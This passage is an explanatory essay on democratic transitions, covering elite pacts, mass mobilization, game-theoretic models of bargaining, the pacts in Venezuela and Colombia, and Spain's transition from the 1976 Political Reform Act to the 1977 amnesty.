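# Elite Pacts and Mass Mobilization in Transitions to Democracy

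## What pacts, founding elections and mass mobilization are

*How Countries Democratize* (Huntington, 1991) counts over thirty countries that moved from authoritarian rule to democracy between 1974 and 1990, in Latin America, East Asia, and southern and eastern Europe. Their transitions differed widely, with neighbouring Portugal and Spain at the extremes. In Lisbon on 25 April 1974, junior and mid-ranking army officers overthrew the Portuguese dictatorship in less than a day. Crowds filled the streets, and over the next year and a half workers occupied factories and farm labourers occupied estates. In Madrid in October 1977, two years after the death of the dictator Francisco Franco, party leaders, from former regime officials to Communists, met at the Moncloa Palace, the prime minister's residence, and signed an agreement on wages, prices and political reforms. According to *Modes of Transition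 and Democratization* (Munck and Leff, 1997), this contrast strongly influenced early research on how dictatorships end. Most of the field's vocabulary dates from that research.

### Transition, liberalization and consolidation

A transition is the interval between one political regime and the next, where "regime" means the rules, written or not, by which people compete for power and use it. O'Donnell and Schmitter (1986), in *Transitions from Authoritarian Rule*, say a transition begins only when authoritarian rulers, or some faction of them, announce that they will extend people's rights, and other people believe them. O'Donnell and Schmitter do not count General Augusto Pinochet's 1980 plebiscite in Chile as the start of a transition, because its purpose was to ratify the regime. A transition ends when a new regime is in place, whether that is a democracy, another dictatorship or a revolutionary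 government.

Between the old regime and the new one, the rules are unclear, and the contenders fight over rules that will decide who wins later. The resulting rules, guarantees and exclusions are the founding terms of the new regime. O'Donnell and Schmitter thought that the outgoing rulers mostly control whatever rules exist during a transition. Mainwaring (1989), in *Transitions to Democracy and Democratic Consolidation*, accepts this only for the early months, since the rulers gradually lose the power to decide alone. If Mainwaring is right, the founding terms depend a good deal on how early the two sides settle them.

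Liberalization and democratization are different, though they often occur together. Rulers liberalize when they begin to respect rights that protect people from arbitrary treatment, such as fair trial, free speech and freedom of association. They democratize when they make themselves answerable to citizens, above all by holding elections that they can lose. Many rulers want only to liberalize, hoping to relieve pressure and win support while they keep power. But liberalization is hard to contain, because once a few people have criticized the government in public and gone unpunished, others conclude that the risk has fallen and do the same.

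The distinction can change the dating of a transition by years. Most analysts start Brazil's transition in 1974, when the military government began to relax its rule. Munck and Leff start it in 1982 because, they argue, the generals were until then seeking wider support for an authoritarian regime. They end it in 1990, when the first directly elected president took office, although a civilian had been president since 1985.

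Consolidation, if it happens, comes after a transition. A democracy is consolidated when no important group seriously tries to overthrow or bypass democratic rules. Mainwaring objects to writers who still spoke of Argentina's "transition to democracy" nearly four years after an elected government had taken over, because Argentina already had a democracy and its problem was keeping it. Schmitter, in *Reflections on 'Transitology'*, describes an intermediate condition, "unconsolidated democracy", in which a country meets all the minimum standards for democracy but its parties never agree on rules for competing with one another, and bend the formal rules when they get the chance.

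### Pacts, first elections and crowds

A pact is a negotiated agreement among a limited set of leaders that sets rules and guarantees each side's vital interests. *Getting to Democracy* (Karl, 1991) finds four kinds of bargain in the large founding pacts. Civilians and officers settle what the armed forces will keep and whether officers who committed crimes will face trial. Politicians agree on the form of government and the voting system. Employers, unions and the state agree on property and labour relations. Divided societies may also reach a religious or ethnic settlement. Formal talks on such matters between a ruling party and its opposition, as in Poland and Hungary in 1989, are usually called a round table.

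Karl acknowledges that pacts are undemocratic in that they take questions away from voters. In Colombia at the end of the 1950s, the parties settled in advance who would hold the presidency for well over a decade. In Venezuela, the competing parties all promised the same kind of economic programme, so the voters' choice among them made little difference to economic policy. The justification is that generals and property owners who fear losing everything in an election may prevent it, and a guarantee secures their consent. Pacts vary a good deal in how undemocratic they are. Linz and Stepan (1996), in *The Implications of Prior Regime Type for Transition Paths and Consolidation Tasks*, point out that leaders can also use a pact to dismantle a dictatorship quickly and set an early date for free elections. They class a pact as clearly undemocratic when its makers design it to exclude some groups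 permanently and heavily over-represent others.

A founding election is the first competitive national election after authoritarian rule. Rulers often call one hoping to win, but Mainwaring finds that they are usually disappointed, partly because they have spent years denouncing political parties and have no effective party of their own. Brazil and Spain were the exceptions. Announcing an election also shifts influence within the opposition. Schmitter recalls that parties had seldom done much to bring down the dictatorships, but that once they expected an election with an uncertain outcome, they pushed aside the movements and individuals who had done more.

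Mass mobilization is large-scale collective action by ordinary people, such as strikes, demonstrations and occupations, aimed at changing the regime. Its timing varies more than early theory predicted. O'Donnell and Schmitter described a cycle in which people stay quiet under repression, rise up as it eases and go home once the new regime is in place. In Czechoslovakia, almost daily rallies and a brief general strike came at the very start of the transition in November 1989, and Communist leaders who had refused all change gave way within about two weeks. In Argentina, there was surprisingly little mobilization just after the armed forces lost the Falklands/Malvinas war in 1982. Mainwaring notes that it grew after the government had already announced elections, when a transition was almost certain.

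### Four modes of transition

Karl sorts transitions along two axes: whether leaders or masses drive the change, and whether the sides compromise or use force. Crossing the axes gives four modes of transition. Leaders who bargain with one another produce a pact. Leaders already in power who dictate the new rules, with force behind them, produce a transition by imposition from above. Where mass pressure leads to a compromise, the mode is reform under pressure. Where the confrontation ends with the removal of the old rulers, and they do not negotiate the terms of their exit, it is a rupture. (Schmitter labels this corner "revolution", but several regimes in it collapsed without one.)

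The table classifies ten countries under this scheme. The dates run from the first credible opening, or the fall of the old rulers, to the installation of the new regime. Some dates, such as Brazil's, are debatable.

| Country | Transition | Founding election | Closest mode | Also fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 1974–1976 | April 1975 | Rupture | Pact, between officers and parties |
| Greece | July–November 1974 | November 1974 | Rupture | No clear second mode |
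| Spain | 1975–1978 | June 1977 | Pact | Imposition from above, at the start |
| Brazil | 1982–1990 | November 1986 (congress), November 1989 (president) | Imposition from above | Pact |
| Argentina | 1982–1983 | October 1983 | Rupture | No clear second mode |
| Chile | 1988–1990 | December 1989 | Imposition from above | Reform under pressure |
| Poland | 1989–1991 | June 1989 (partly free), October 1991 | Pact | Reform under pressure |
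| Hungary | 1989–1990 | March 1990 | Pact | Reform under pressure |
| Czechoslovakia | 1989–1990 | June 1990 | Rupture | Reform under pressure |
| Romania | 1989–1990 | May 1990 | Rupture | Imposition from above |

The last column poses a difficulty, since Huntington concluded that every historical case combined elements of two or more processes, though nearly all came closer to one than to the others. In Karl's account, Poland passed through most of the types in the grid within a decade. It began with reform when the trade union Solidarity arose, moved towards a pact in 1981, fell back into imposition when the military clamped down, returned to a pact in 1989, and ended in reform again when the election went much further than the negotiators had planned. Spain also changed course when moderates on both sides, who had first agreed to reform Franco's institutions, later negotiated their replacement.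 Linz and Stepan call the whole process *reforma pactada–ruptura pactada*, a pacted reform followed by a pacted break.

Specialists also disagree about individual cases. Huntington describes Chile's transition as led from inside the regime. Munck and Leff call it "reform from below" because the push came from groups that Pinochet had excluded, even though those groups had to work entirely within his laws. Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete. In Czechoslovakia, Huntington sees government and opposition acting jointly, while Munck and Leff see talks so one-sided that they amounted to capitulation. Huntington says the Communists led Hungary's transition, while Munck and Leff say the Communists and the opposition shared the lead.

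Greece and Argentina show another weakness in the scheme. Both count as ruptures, yet in each case military failure abroad, more than any crowd, ended the regime. In Romania, crowds and defecting soldiers did bring down Nicolae Ceaușescu in December 1989, but men from the Communist party's ranks took charge and decided the terms of the transition. Linz and Stepan regard this as a constant danger where personal rule has left no organized opposition, since people close to the fallen ruler can claim to speak for the uprising.

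For these reasons it may be more useful to order the cases by how much control the old rulers kept, as Mainwaring does. In Spain and Brazil they started the transition and remained decisive throughout. In Peru and Uruguay they were weaker but could still impose some of the rules. In Argentina, Greece and Portugal they had suffered a major defeat, though the Argentine military, humiliated in 1982, still protected some of its interests.

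### What the dispute is about

One school holds that lasting democracies come from agreements among leaders, and that crowds endanger them. Dankwart Rustow argued in 1970 that a small circle of leaders is likely to play a disproportionate part. Samuel Huntington wrote in 1984 that lasting democracies have "seldom, if ever, been instituted by mass popular action". *Mass Mobilization and the Durability of New Democracies* (Kadivar 2018) calls this the "elitist approach" and tests it statistically. Welsh (1994) summarizes a related claim by Karl and Schmitter that the most successful transitions occur by pact or imposition, with the incumbents keeping some control.

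The argument depends on divisions inside each camp. A ruling group contains hardliners, who want to keep the regime as it is, and softliners, who are willing to open it. Among the regime's opponents, moderates would accept guarantees for the old rulers and radicals would not. The fear is that if mass protest puts the radicals in the lead, hardliners will have a reason to stage a coup. Latin American history partly supports this fear. Karl observes that reformist governments there had been the most fragile and that their own militaries had frequently overthrown them. But Karl thinks the Cold War was partly responsible, because opponents identified mass movements with Soviet communism. Karl also thinks such governments might do better after the Cold War ended.

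The other school replies that rulers rarely give up power unless forced to. Mainwaring finds few true democrats among the officials who began liberalizing; most expected to remain in charge under looser rules. On this view, unions, neighbourhood associations and church groups turned limited openings into real transitions, much as labour movements had earlier helped bring democracy to Europe. Mobilization should also make the result more inclusive, because people absent from the negotiations have less reason to expect anything from the agreement. Karl, who otherwise thinks well of pacts, also worries that the guarantees that persuade the powerful to accept democracy may "freeze" it, leaving later governments unable to do much about inequality.

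The two schools disagree less than their slogans suggest. In the same 1984 passage, Huntington also said that democracy had almost always come as much from the top down as from the bottom up, so he did not credit leaders alone. O'Donnell and Schmitter thought that widespread violence drastically reduced the chances of democracy, but they treated strikes and demonstrations as a normal part of transitions. Mainwaring agrees that a regime has to split before protest can do much, but he disputes where the splits come from. On his reading, some rulers in Argentina between 1969 and 1973 turned to liberalization because mobilization was already weakening the regime. A pact that appears to be the work of leaders may therefore be a result of mobilization. Karl guessed that the most durable transitions would combine compromise with as much organized mass participation as possible, in which case the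 choice between the schools is partly a false one.

Four kinds of evidence bear on this, each with its own weakness. Bargaining theory can show why a promise would or would not hold, but only by assuming what each side wants. Country histories can establish who demanded what and when, but a single history cannot show what would have happened without the pact or the strike. Comparative studies follow one term, such as an amnesty or an electoral rule, through several countries and can partly separate its effects from those of the whole transition. Statistics and surveys can test whether a pattern holds widely, but results about "pacted transitions" depend on how researchers coded cases like Chile and Czechoslovakia, and researchers have paid far more attention to successful pacts than to failed attempts. It is also debatable whether all these countries belong in one sample, because the main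 danger in Latin America was the army, whereas in Eastern Europe it was the ruling party's grip on the administration and the economy. Schmitter and Karl argued that such differences do not rule out comparison, in an exchange that Bunce reviews in *Should Transitologists Be Grounded?* Their argument seems right for questions about bargaining and first elections, but less safe for claims about what an army will tolerate.

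## Why rulers and oppositions bargain

Until the 1970s, most political scientists explained democracy by the conditions that preceded it, such as national wealth, a large middle class or a tolerant culture. Di Palma (1990), in *To Craft Democracies*, mentions a list of forty-nine conditions for Third World democracy. Spain's transition exposed a weakness in this approach. By Franco's death, the country was richer and more like the rest of Europe than in the 1930s, which favoured democracy, but the old regime was intact and had arranged its own succession. Di Palma recalls that the experts either withheld judgment or gave bleak forecasts. When democracy came anyway, through a deal between former Franco officials and their opponents, many analysts concluded that they had paid too little attention to what politicians do during a transition. Di Palma calls this work "crafting", which includes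 which democratic rules the politicians choose, whether they negotiate them or act alone, who allies with whom, and how fast they move.

Colomer (1994), in *Teorías de la transición*, points out that O'Donnell had first explained Latin America's dictatorships by the strains of industrialization, but later explained their fall by the choices of a few leaders. Critics found this inconsistent, and thought it made dictatorship look more inevitable than democracy. O'Donnell and Schmitter conceded that the change might be "a sign of intellectual flexibility—or of theoretical fuzziness". They argued, however, that the two processes differ, because during a transition nobody can say in advance which side a class, a party or an army will take.

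### From a split in the regime to a series of pacts

O'Donnell and Schmitter begin with a weakness of the dictatorships founded after 1945. Unlike fascist rulers between the wars, most of the later rulers could not present dictatorship as a permanent system, so they repressed people while promising democracy in the future. Softliners in the regime conclude that it will soon need elections of some kind and must restore some freedoms first, though earlier they may have been as willing to use repression as anyone else. The hardliners include opportunists, whom a new government could buy off, and a core who believe their mission is to rid the country of democracy's "disorders".

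Softliners would have the most control over an opening if they began it while the regime was succeeding, but their colleagues see the least reason to take the risk then. Brazil and Spain came closest to this favourable timing, with fairly confident rulers and a weak opposition. In Greece, Peru and Argentina (around 1970), even most insiders thought the regime had failed, and strong civilian oppositions heavily influenced the decision to open.

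Once the softliners prevail, bargaining can pass through three "moments", though O'Donnell and Schmitter warn that in practice these overlap. In the first, the military moment, a leader whom the officers trust restores basic rights and tolerates some criticism. In return, prominent civilians and moderate opponents agree to avoid violence, to wait before claiming power, and not to seek punishment of officers for past abuses. This produces a milder dictatorship, or *dictablanda*, which seldom lasts because freer speech soon brings far more people into politics.

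In the political moment, party leaders make the bargain. They agree to keep some policies off the agenda, divide offices among themselves and exclude competitors, and each promises not to call on the army or the crowds. They may write an electoral law that handicaps unwelcome parties, or take turns in the presidency. O'Donnell and Schmitter call the result a *democradura*, a limited democracy, and expected it to outlast a *dictablanda* because its politicians keep benefiting after the original danger has passed. They also expected it to decay, because parties with a guaranteed share of office have little reason to compete. Such parties grow complacent and corrupt, and in time they lose control of their followers. The pact can then collapse, since that control was what the leaders had brought to the bargain.

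An economic pact among employers, unions and the state is the hardest to carry out. The outgoing regime has usually repressed the unions and interfered with business associations, so the negotiators cannot promise that their members will comply. O'Donnell and Schmitter considered Spain's Moncloa Pacts a partial success.

Like Karl, they admitted that such bargains "move the polity toward democracy by undemocratic means". They did not think pacts were necessary, but still considered them desirable wherever possible because they believed pacts made a workable democracy more likely.

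When repression eases, artists and intellectuals are the first to test the limits, followed by professional bodies and human rights groups, and then by workers with years of accumulated grievances. Sometimes these groups merge into what O'Donnell and Schmitter call a popular upsurge. They found this more likely when a transition is short and unexpected, since people then have little time to discover how much they disagree. An upsurge pushes the transition further than it would otherwise go, but it is "always ephemeral". Demonstrators tire, the authorities co-opt or arrest some of them, and the compromises disillusion others. Parties that expect to do well in an election also restrain their own militants so that the vote will go ahead. O'Donnell and Schmitter were unsure whether an upsurge makes a coup more likely. The risk seemed lower when there were few protests, but mass demonstrations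 could also make plotters hesitate for fear of starting a civil war.

Ruth Berins Collier objected in *Paths toward Democracy* (1999) that theorists of this kind bring workers into their accounts too late. She argued that labour protest in countries such as Spain, Peru and Argentina had weakened the dictatorships before their leaders looked for a way out. O'Donnell and Schmitter's own material offers some support, since they report that mass strikes paralysed Venezuela in 1958 and forced the dictator Marcos Pérez Jiménez to surrender power. Venezuela's famous pact came afterwards. This sequence fits Mainwaring's point that protest can itself cause the split inside a regime.

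### A game with four players

In *Democracy and the Market* (1991), Adam Przeworski treats the choice of allies as a game. The softliners (Przeworski's "reformers") can stay with the hardliners or ally with the moderates, and the moderates can ally with the softliners or the radicals. The table shows a version of the game. The first number in each cell is the outcome's rank for the softliners and the second is its rank for the moderates, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

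| | Moderates side with radicals | Moderates side with softliners |
|---|---|---|
| **Softliners side with hardliners** | Dictatorship survives unchanged (2, 1) | Dictatorship survives, with concessions (4, 2) |
| **Softliners side with moderates** | Democracy without guarantees (1, 4) | Democracy with guarantees (3, 3) |

If the moderates join the radicals, the softliners get 2 by staying with the hardliners and 1 by deserting them. If the moderates approach the softliners instead, the softliners get 4 by staying and 3 by deserting. The softliners therefore do better with the hardliners whatever the moderates do. The moderates expect this, so they accept concessions (2) rather than a fight they would lose (1), and the dictatorship survives in a gentler form. These rankings fit softliners with no following of their own, who would lose office under democracy even if it guaranteed their safety.

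If the softliners come to believe that they can win a good share of the vote, democracy with guarantees rises to 4 for them and concessions fall to 3. This change alone does not bring about democracy. Once the softliners ally with the moderates, the moderates gain by dropping them for the radicals, because democracy without guarantees is worth 4 to the moderates and democracy with guarantees only 3. The softliners then go back to the hardliners, the moderates return to ask for concessions, and the cycle repeats. The moderates must also come to prefer democracy with guarantees, perhaps because they fear the radicals or expect the army to overthrow any democracy that threatens it. If the moderates' top two choices switch places, democracy with guarantees is worth 4 to both sides and becomes the only stable outcome, since neither gains by abandoning it.

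Hermansson (1992), in *Democratization of Eastern Europe*, reaches the same result with a simpler version of Przeworski's ideas. The model has two players, a regime and an opposition, and each can compromise or confront. Both want to avoid civil war and subjection to the other side, so each has four plausible ways to rank the outcomes, which makes sixteen possible pairings. Mutual compromise is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side would gain by switching alone, only if both sides rank it first. Hermansson concludes that, in this model, democracy needs convinced democrats.

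That seems too strong, because generals may rank a compromise first without caring about democracy. They may expect their party to win a third of the seats, or ruling alone may have become too difficult. Hermansson also objects that the two sides face the choice repeatedly. People who would cheat if they faced it only once may keep a bargain if cheating would lose them every later one.

Threats can change the rankings. As Hermansson reads Przeworski, a regime becomes more willing to compromise when the opposition becomes more willing to confront it. If a wave of strikes makes limited concessions unworkable, softliners value those concessions less and can be pushed towards the moderates. On this reasoning, pressure from below helps make leaders bargain. But the moderates must be able to restrain that pressure once there is an agreement, or the softliners will not expect the guarantees to hold.

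Nancy Bermeo questioned even this condition in "Myths of Moderation" (1997). She pointed to transitions, including Portugal's, in which democracy arrived even though strikes, occupations and political violence continued. Her explanation was that the elites whose consent mattered expected the extremists to lose the elections. This is a serious objection to the advice that oppositions should keep their followers at home. It is a weaker objection to the game itself, because its rankings of outcomes depend on what the softliners expect from democracy, and they may have little to fear from a noisy radical movement with 10 per cent of the vote.

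The game has only one player for each camp, so it cannot show how suddenly opinion within a camp can shift. In an early paper, *Some Problems in the Study of the Transition to Democracy*, Przeworski considers one member of a ruling bloc deciding whether to support liberalization. The outcome for that member depends on how many colleagues do the same. An officer who supports it alone may lose his or her career, while one who joins a majority shares the credit. Przeworski describes softliners and moderates as averse to risk, and hardliners and their most uncompromising opponents as insensitive to it, so the people in the middle wait and then move together. Hermansson suggests a similar mechanism for the growing demonstrations in Leipzig and Prague in 1989. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be marching before he or she joins, so a small first crowd can set off a much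 larger one.

### Why promises need guarantees

Guarantees may not hold once given, although both sides in the game assume they will. *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (Acemoglu and Robinson 2006) uses this commitment problem to explain why rulers facing a revolt would give people the vote when they could simply give them money.

In a hypothetical country that produces 100 a year, the rulers keep 70 and the majority gets 30. A tax on the rulers could make the split 50–50. A revolt would do some damage, leaving the majority with 40 a year and the rulers with nothing. It can succeed only this year, because the army has just lost a war. Over ten years, a revolt is worth 400 to the majority. The rulers offer to pay the tax every year, which would be worth 500, and the majority would accept if it believed them. But the army will have recovered by next year, and the rulers will then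 have no reason to pay. The majority can count on only 50 this year and 30 in each of the next nine, a total of 320, so it revolts. If the rulers instead hand over the power to set taxes, the majority can collect 50 every year without relying on the rulers' goodwill. The rulers also get 500 over the ten years, whereas a revolt would leave them with nothing.

If the army will instead be weak again in five of the nine later years, the rulers will have to pay in those years too. The majority can then expect 50 in six years and 30 in the other four, a total of 420, which is more than a revolt would bring, so it accepts the promise and the rulers stay in power. Oddly, then, a movement that can always threaten the regime may win benefits without democracy, while one with only a brief opportunity has to insist on a change in who governs.

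Democracy then creates the same problem in reverse. Once the officers have returned to barracks, the majority could raise the tax and leave the rich with 30 a year. If the rich could have kept 40 by repression, they will not give up power in return for a verbal promise of moderation. They will want a guarantee that is hard to take back, such as a constitutional clause, a veto in an upper house or control over military appointments. A pact can offer such guarantees, but the main difficulty is that they reassure the old rulers only to the extent that later majorities cannot easily remove them.

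Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that they leave out important questions to get sharp answers to a few. For example, their basic account simplifies the conflict to one over redistribution between rich and poor. For the transitions after 1974, this probably overstates what property owners had to fear. Looking back after more than twenty-five years, Schmitter found that the new democracies had threatened privileged groups much less than expected. Those groups discovered that elected governments protected their interests about as well as dictators had, so they lost a major reason to want the dictators back. If so, some of the guarantees they had extracted were unnecessary, though nobody could have been sure of that at the time.

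Models like these help identify which assumption a conclusion depends on. In the table, a negotiated democracy requires two changes of preference, which is easy to miss in a narrative about far-sighted leaders. But the modeler has to assume what each side wants, and may be tempted to infer it from the outcome. That makes the explanation circular, because any pact would then prove that both sides preferred a pact. In 1992 Hermansson described Przeworski's ideas as untested models, illustrated mainly by Poland. Hermansson also doubted whether a fixed game could describe East Germany or Czechoslovakia, where the players and their options changed within weeks. Colomer thinks game theory is most useful for the period between liberalization and the first free election, when the contenders have identified one another but do not yet know how strong each is.

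Rulers also often misjudge the strategic situation they are in. Mainwaring cites Hugo Banzer of Bolivia, who began an electoral transition in November 1977 without feeling defeated, and General Alejandro Lanusse of Argentina, who in the early 1970s eventually conceded almost everything he had hoped to block. Had either foreseen the result, he might never have begun. Some pacts may therefore result more from one side's error than from a balance of interests. Gates and Humes devote a chapter of *Games, Information, and Politics* (1997) to the role of information in Przeworski's account.

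### Frozen democracy in Venezuela and Colombia

Pacts need guarantees that are hard to remove, which is why Karl worries that they freeze democracy. *The Legacy of Transitions* (Encarnación, 2003) summarizes Karl's argument that the leaders who sign a pact get used to settling things among themselves, which Karl calls a "pact to make pacts". Unions accept limits in return for recognition and lose the capacity to press for more. Encarnación also quotes Przeworski, who added that the signatories can become "cartels of incumbents against contenders".

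This argument came largely from the Venezuelan case. In October 1958, nine months after the dictator Pérez Jiménez fell, the leaders of three parties signed the Pact of Punto Fijo. They agreed to respect the result of the coming election, share cabinet posts whoever won, and follow a common minimum programme. They left out the Communists, who had helped to overthrow him. Karl found that the settlement set economic limits the labour movement could not cross. Przeworski considered the pact very useful for organizing peaceful changes of government, but wrote that the parties charged a "permanent rent" for obeying the rules.

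Colombia's National Front was more rigid. The Liberals and Conservatives, whose followers had been killing one another since the 1940s, alternated in the presidency from 1958 to 1974 and divided legislative seats and public posts equally. Other parties could compete only by running candidates under one of the two labels. Voters had consented to having fewer choices when they approved the basic scheme in a plebiscite in December 1957.

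Both pacts achieved what their makers most wanted. Killing between Colombia's two parties declined sharply, and both countries kept elected civilian governments through the 1960s and 1970s while the military took power in most of South America. O'Donnell and Schmitter stressed this contrast. They acknowledged the heavy social costs of the two pacts, but pointed out that every Latin American democracy without a pact, except Costa Rica, had at some time fallen to authoritarian rule, with social costs as bad or worse.

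The comparison is weak evidence. It rests on two successes, one of which had oil money to satisfy every party to the bargain, and it omits failed attempts at a pact. O'Donnell and Schmitter's forecast based on it has also done poorly. In 1986 they thought that Peru, Bolivia, Ecuador, the Dominican Republic and Argentina, all without political pacts, had worse prospects than southern Europe. Schmitter later reported that none of the countries in their study had suffered a sudden return to autocracy. This slightly overstates the record, since Peru's president closed the congress with the army's help in 1992. Even so, Argentina's democracy has survived since 1983 without a founding pact.

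The way the two pacts ended only partly fits Karl's thesis. In Venezuela, oil income fell in the 1980s and the parties had less to share out. When the government raised fuel prices and bus fares in February 1989, riots broke out in Caracas and troops killed hundreds of people. Officers attempted two coups in 1992. Hugo Chávez, who led the first, won the presidency in 1998 by campaigning against the old parties, and a new constitution replaced theirs the following year. This is close to the decay that O'Donnell and Schmitter had predicted, in which party leaders could no longer answer for their followers. But low oil prices would have strained any government, and the system was still capable of some reform, since Venezuelans had begun to elect their state governors in 1989.

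In Colombia, left-wing guerrilla movements grew during the National Front. Many supporters of the former dictator Gustavo Rojas Pinilla believed that he lost the 1970 presidential election through fraud, and one armed group, the M-19, took its name from the date of the vote. The two parties went on sharing posts well after 1974. Yet in 1991 an elected assembly, in which the demobilized M-19 was one of the largest groups, wrote a much more open constitution. The pact did serious harm by excluding people for about a generation, but the exclusion was not permanent. Karl's thesis is therefore better at describing how such democracies work for several decades than at predicting how they end.

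Defenders of pacts can reply that these drawbacks came later, and that advocates of negotiation had more urgent concerns. In *Democratization Revisited*, Przeworski recalls that he and other scholars working on transitions around 1980 "were concerned first and foremost about stopping the killing", and acknowledges that they neglected long-term processes.

Encarnación goes further and argues that pacts need not freeze anything, citing Spain, where politicians negotiated almost every step and democracy still consolidated. Encarnación attributes this to two conditions. The negotiations included a wide range of parties, and those parties had deep roots in society, which kept their leaders tied to people outside the talks. Venezuela's largest party also had deep roots in 1958, among unions and peasants, but the Communists took no part in the negotiations there, whereas Spain's Communists took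 part and signed. Inclusion may therefore matter more than roots, though a single favourable case is not enough to establish this.

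## Spain, 1975 to the present

Theorists cite the Spanish transition more than any other, and Encarnación's defence of pacts relies on it. Edles (1995), in *Rethinking democratic transition*, quotes a description of Spain as "the very model of modern elite settlement". That description fits the period after the founding election of June 1977, when party leaders agreed on an amnesty, an economic programme and a constitution, but it fits the previous eighteen months much less well. Sánchez-Cuenca (2012), in *El cambio político en la transición española*, argues that the regime dismantled itself with almost no involvement from the opposition, and that consensus began only after the election.

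### The parliament that voted for its own replacement

Franco left behind King Juan Carlos, Prime Minister Carlos Arias Navarro, and a parliament, the Cortes, with about 530 members, none of them freely elected. According to Sánchez Navarro's *The Political Transition of the Francoist Cortes* (1990), they included ministers, Franco's personal appointees, officials of the single party and the single union, representatives of local government, and about a hundred "family representatives" for whom only heads of household and married women could vote.

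Arias tried to reform the Francoist system one law at a time, which allowed members of the Cortes to accept the harmless parts and resist the rest. In June 1976 they legalized political parties, but the government, afraid of losing the vote, withdrew the matching change to the penal code, so joining a party was still a crime. In July the King replaced Arias with Adolfo Suárez, the minister in charge of the single party, which dismayed most observers.

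Suárez put the whole reform into one short bill, the Political Reform Act. It based democracy on the sovereign will of the people and created an elected parliament of two chambers with the power to write a new constitution. Its text in the official gazette, BOE (1976), gave it the rank of a Fundamental Law, one of the laws that served as a constitution in Franco's Spain. The method depended on this rank because, under the rule quoted in BOE's *Real Decreto 2635/1976, de 24 de noviembre* (1976), the Cortes could change a Fundamental Law if a referendum then approved the change. Franco loyalists protested that the regime's principles were permanent by law and that members had sworn to uphold them. The bill's sponsors answered that the law declaring them permanent was itself a Fundamental Law and could be amended like the others.

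Sánchez-Cuenca argues that Cortes members who had resisted Arias's milder reforms accepted Suárez's bill because all but a convinced minority mainly wanted to avoid being left behind. Each would therefore support a reform that looked likely to pass. Przeworski describes an officer who similarly waits to see what colleagues will do. Arias's scattered bills gave members no clear signal, whereas Suárez's bill came down to one decisive vote. Because the King had personally chosen Suárez, opposing the bill also meant opposing the King.

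The government still had to bargain with Alianza Popular, a new conservative party led by former ministers of Franco. The party wanted a majority voting system, and its allies in the Cortes could have defeated the bill by abstaining. The government kept proportional representation but made each province a constituency with a minimum number of seats. Before making this concession, it checked through an intermediary that the opposition parties would accept it, because they could have boycotted the election.

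On 18 November 1976 the bill passed by 425 votes to 59, with 13 abstentions, according to the official record (Cortes Españolas, *Diario de las Sesiones del Pleno*, 1976). Some accounts give 435 votes in favour. The military members were the most hostile group. Sánchez Navarro finds that 13 of the 28 voted no, including seven lieutenant-generals. Self-interest probably won the bill some votes. One member remarked during the debate that everyone was wondering "by what method they can return here". About 80 members went on to sit in the parliament of 1977, and almost all of them had voted yes.

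The referendum followed on 15 December. The left asked people to abstain, but turnout reached 77.7 per cent. MDWiki's *1976 Spanish political reform referendum* shows 97.4 per cent of valid votes in favour. The yes vote was 94.2 per cent of all ballots, including blank and spoiled ones, which is why both percentages circulate.

### Strikes, killings and the legalization of the Communists

The Cortes voted during a period of widespread strikes. Spain lost fewer than two million working days to strikes in 1975 and more than twelve million in 1976. In the Basque city of Vitoria on 3 March 1976, after two months of strikes, police fired tear gas into a church full of workers and shot at people as they came out, killing five. Nicolás Sartorius and Alberto Sabio argued in *El final de la dictadura* (2007) that protest of this kind, more than any plan by the King or Suárez, ended the dictatorship.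 On this view, strikes prevented the limited reform that Arias had wanted, a conclusion one could also draw from Collier's argument about labour.

Sánchez-Cuenca examines the question with a monthly series of strike activity and a database of almost 2,000 demonstrations, both compiled with Paloma Aguilar, and concludes that each side is partly right. Protest set reformers against hardliners and made some reform unavoidable. But by mid-March 1976 the government believed it could keep control of the streets, and most Spaniards were too cautious to support a rupture. Sánchez-Cuenca also doubts that Arias's reform was doomed. The government might have agreed with the Cortes on a system that left the opposition a marginal role, and it is hard to know whether the opposition could have mobilized enough people to wreck it.

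The evidence supports a weaker claim than Sartorius and Sabio's. Strikes made it harder for the regime to stay as it was, but they did not determine how much it would change. The opposition's threat to boycott the election may have mattered as much at that stage, because few people in Spain or abroad would have found an election without the left credible.

Legalizing the Communist Party was the hardest test. In July 1976 the Cortes finally changed the penal code, by 245 votes to 175, but included a clause against parties under "international discipline" that sought a totalitarian regime, which everybody understood to mean the Communists. In September Suárez met the senior generals, and many came away believing he had promised never to legalize the party.

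On 24 January 1977 far-right gunmen attacked a labour-law office in Atocha Street in Madrid, run by lawyers close to the Communists, and killed five people. A huge crowd followed the coffins in near silence while Communist Party stewards kept order. In Przeworski's game, softliners need partners who can restrain their followers, and the Communists had shown that they could. Suárez met the party's leader, Santiago Carrillo, in secret a month later and legalized the party on 9 April, during the Easter holiday. The navy minister resigned, and the army's senior council announced that it disapproved but would obey. Within a week the Communists had accepted the monarchy and the national flag.

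This looks like an exchange of guarantees, although nobody signed anything. Sánchez-Cuenca is right that there was no formal negotiation before the election, but the Communist case suggests that informal contacts settled at least one very important term of the new regime's founding.

### The amnesty of October 1977

Manuel Fraga, the leader of Alianza Popular, had hoped for an absolute majority in the June 1977 election, but his party won only 16 of the 350 seats. Suárez's new party, the Union of the Democratic Centre (UCD), came first with 165, and the Socialists won 118. The left and the right won almost equal shares of the vote. Sánchez-Cuenca attributes the agreements of the next two years mainly to this near tie, which those in power had not foreseen.

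The opposition's first demand was a full amnesty. Earlier measures had freed most political prisoners, and many of those still in jail were Basques convicted of violent crimes. The new law, *Ley 46/1977, de 15 de octubre, de Amnistía* (BOE, 1977), covered all politically motivated offences before 15 December 1976, the day of the referendum, whatever their consequences. It covered offences between then and the June election only if they were also meant to restore public liberties or win regional autonomy. It covered later acts, up to 6 October 1977, only if they had involved no serious violence against people. The law also restored the rights of workers dismissed for political or union activity.

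In return, two clauses protected the old regime's officials and police. One covered offences they committed while investigating the acts included in the amnesty. The other covered their crimes "against the exercise of people's rights", a phrase wide enough to include torture. The exchange was uneven, because many of the opponents had already been tried and imprisoned, while hardly any of the officials had been investigated. The army also obtained a limit on the amnesty, under which officers expelled for political reasons received their pensions but not their posts.

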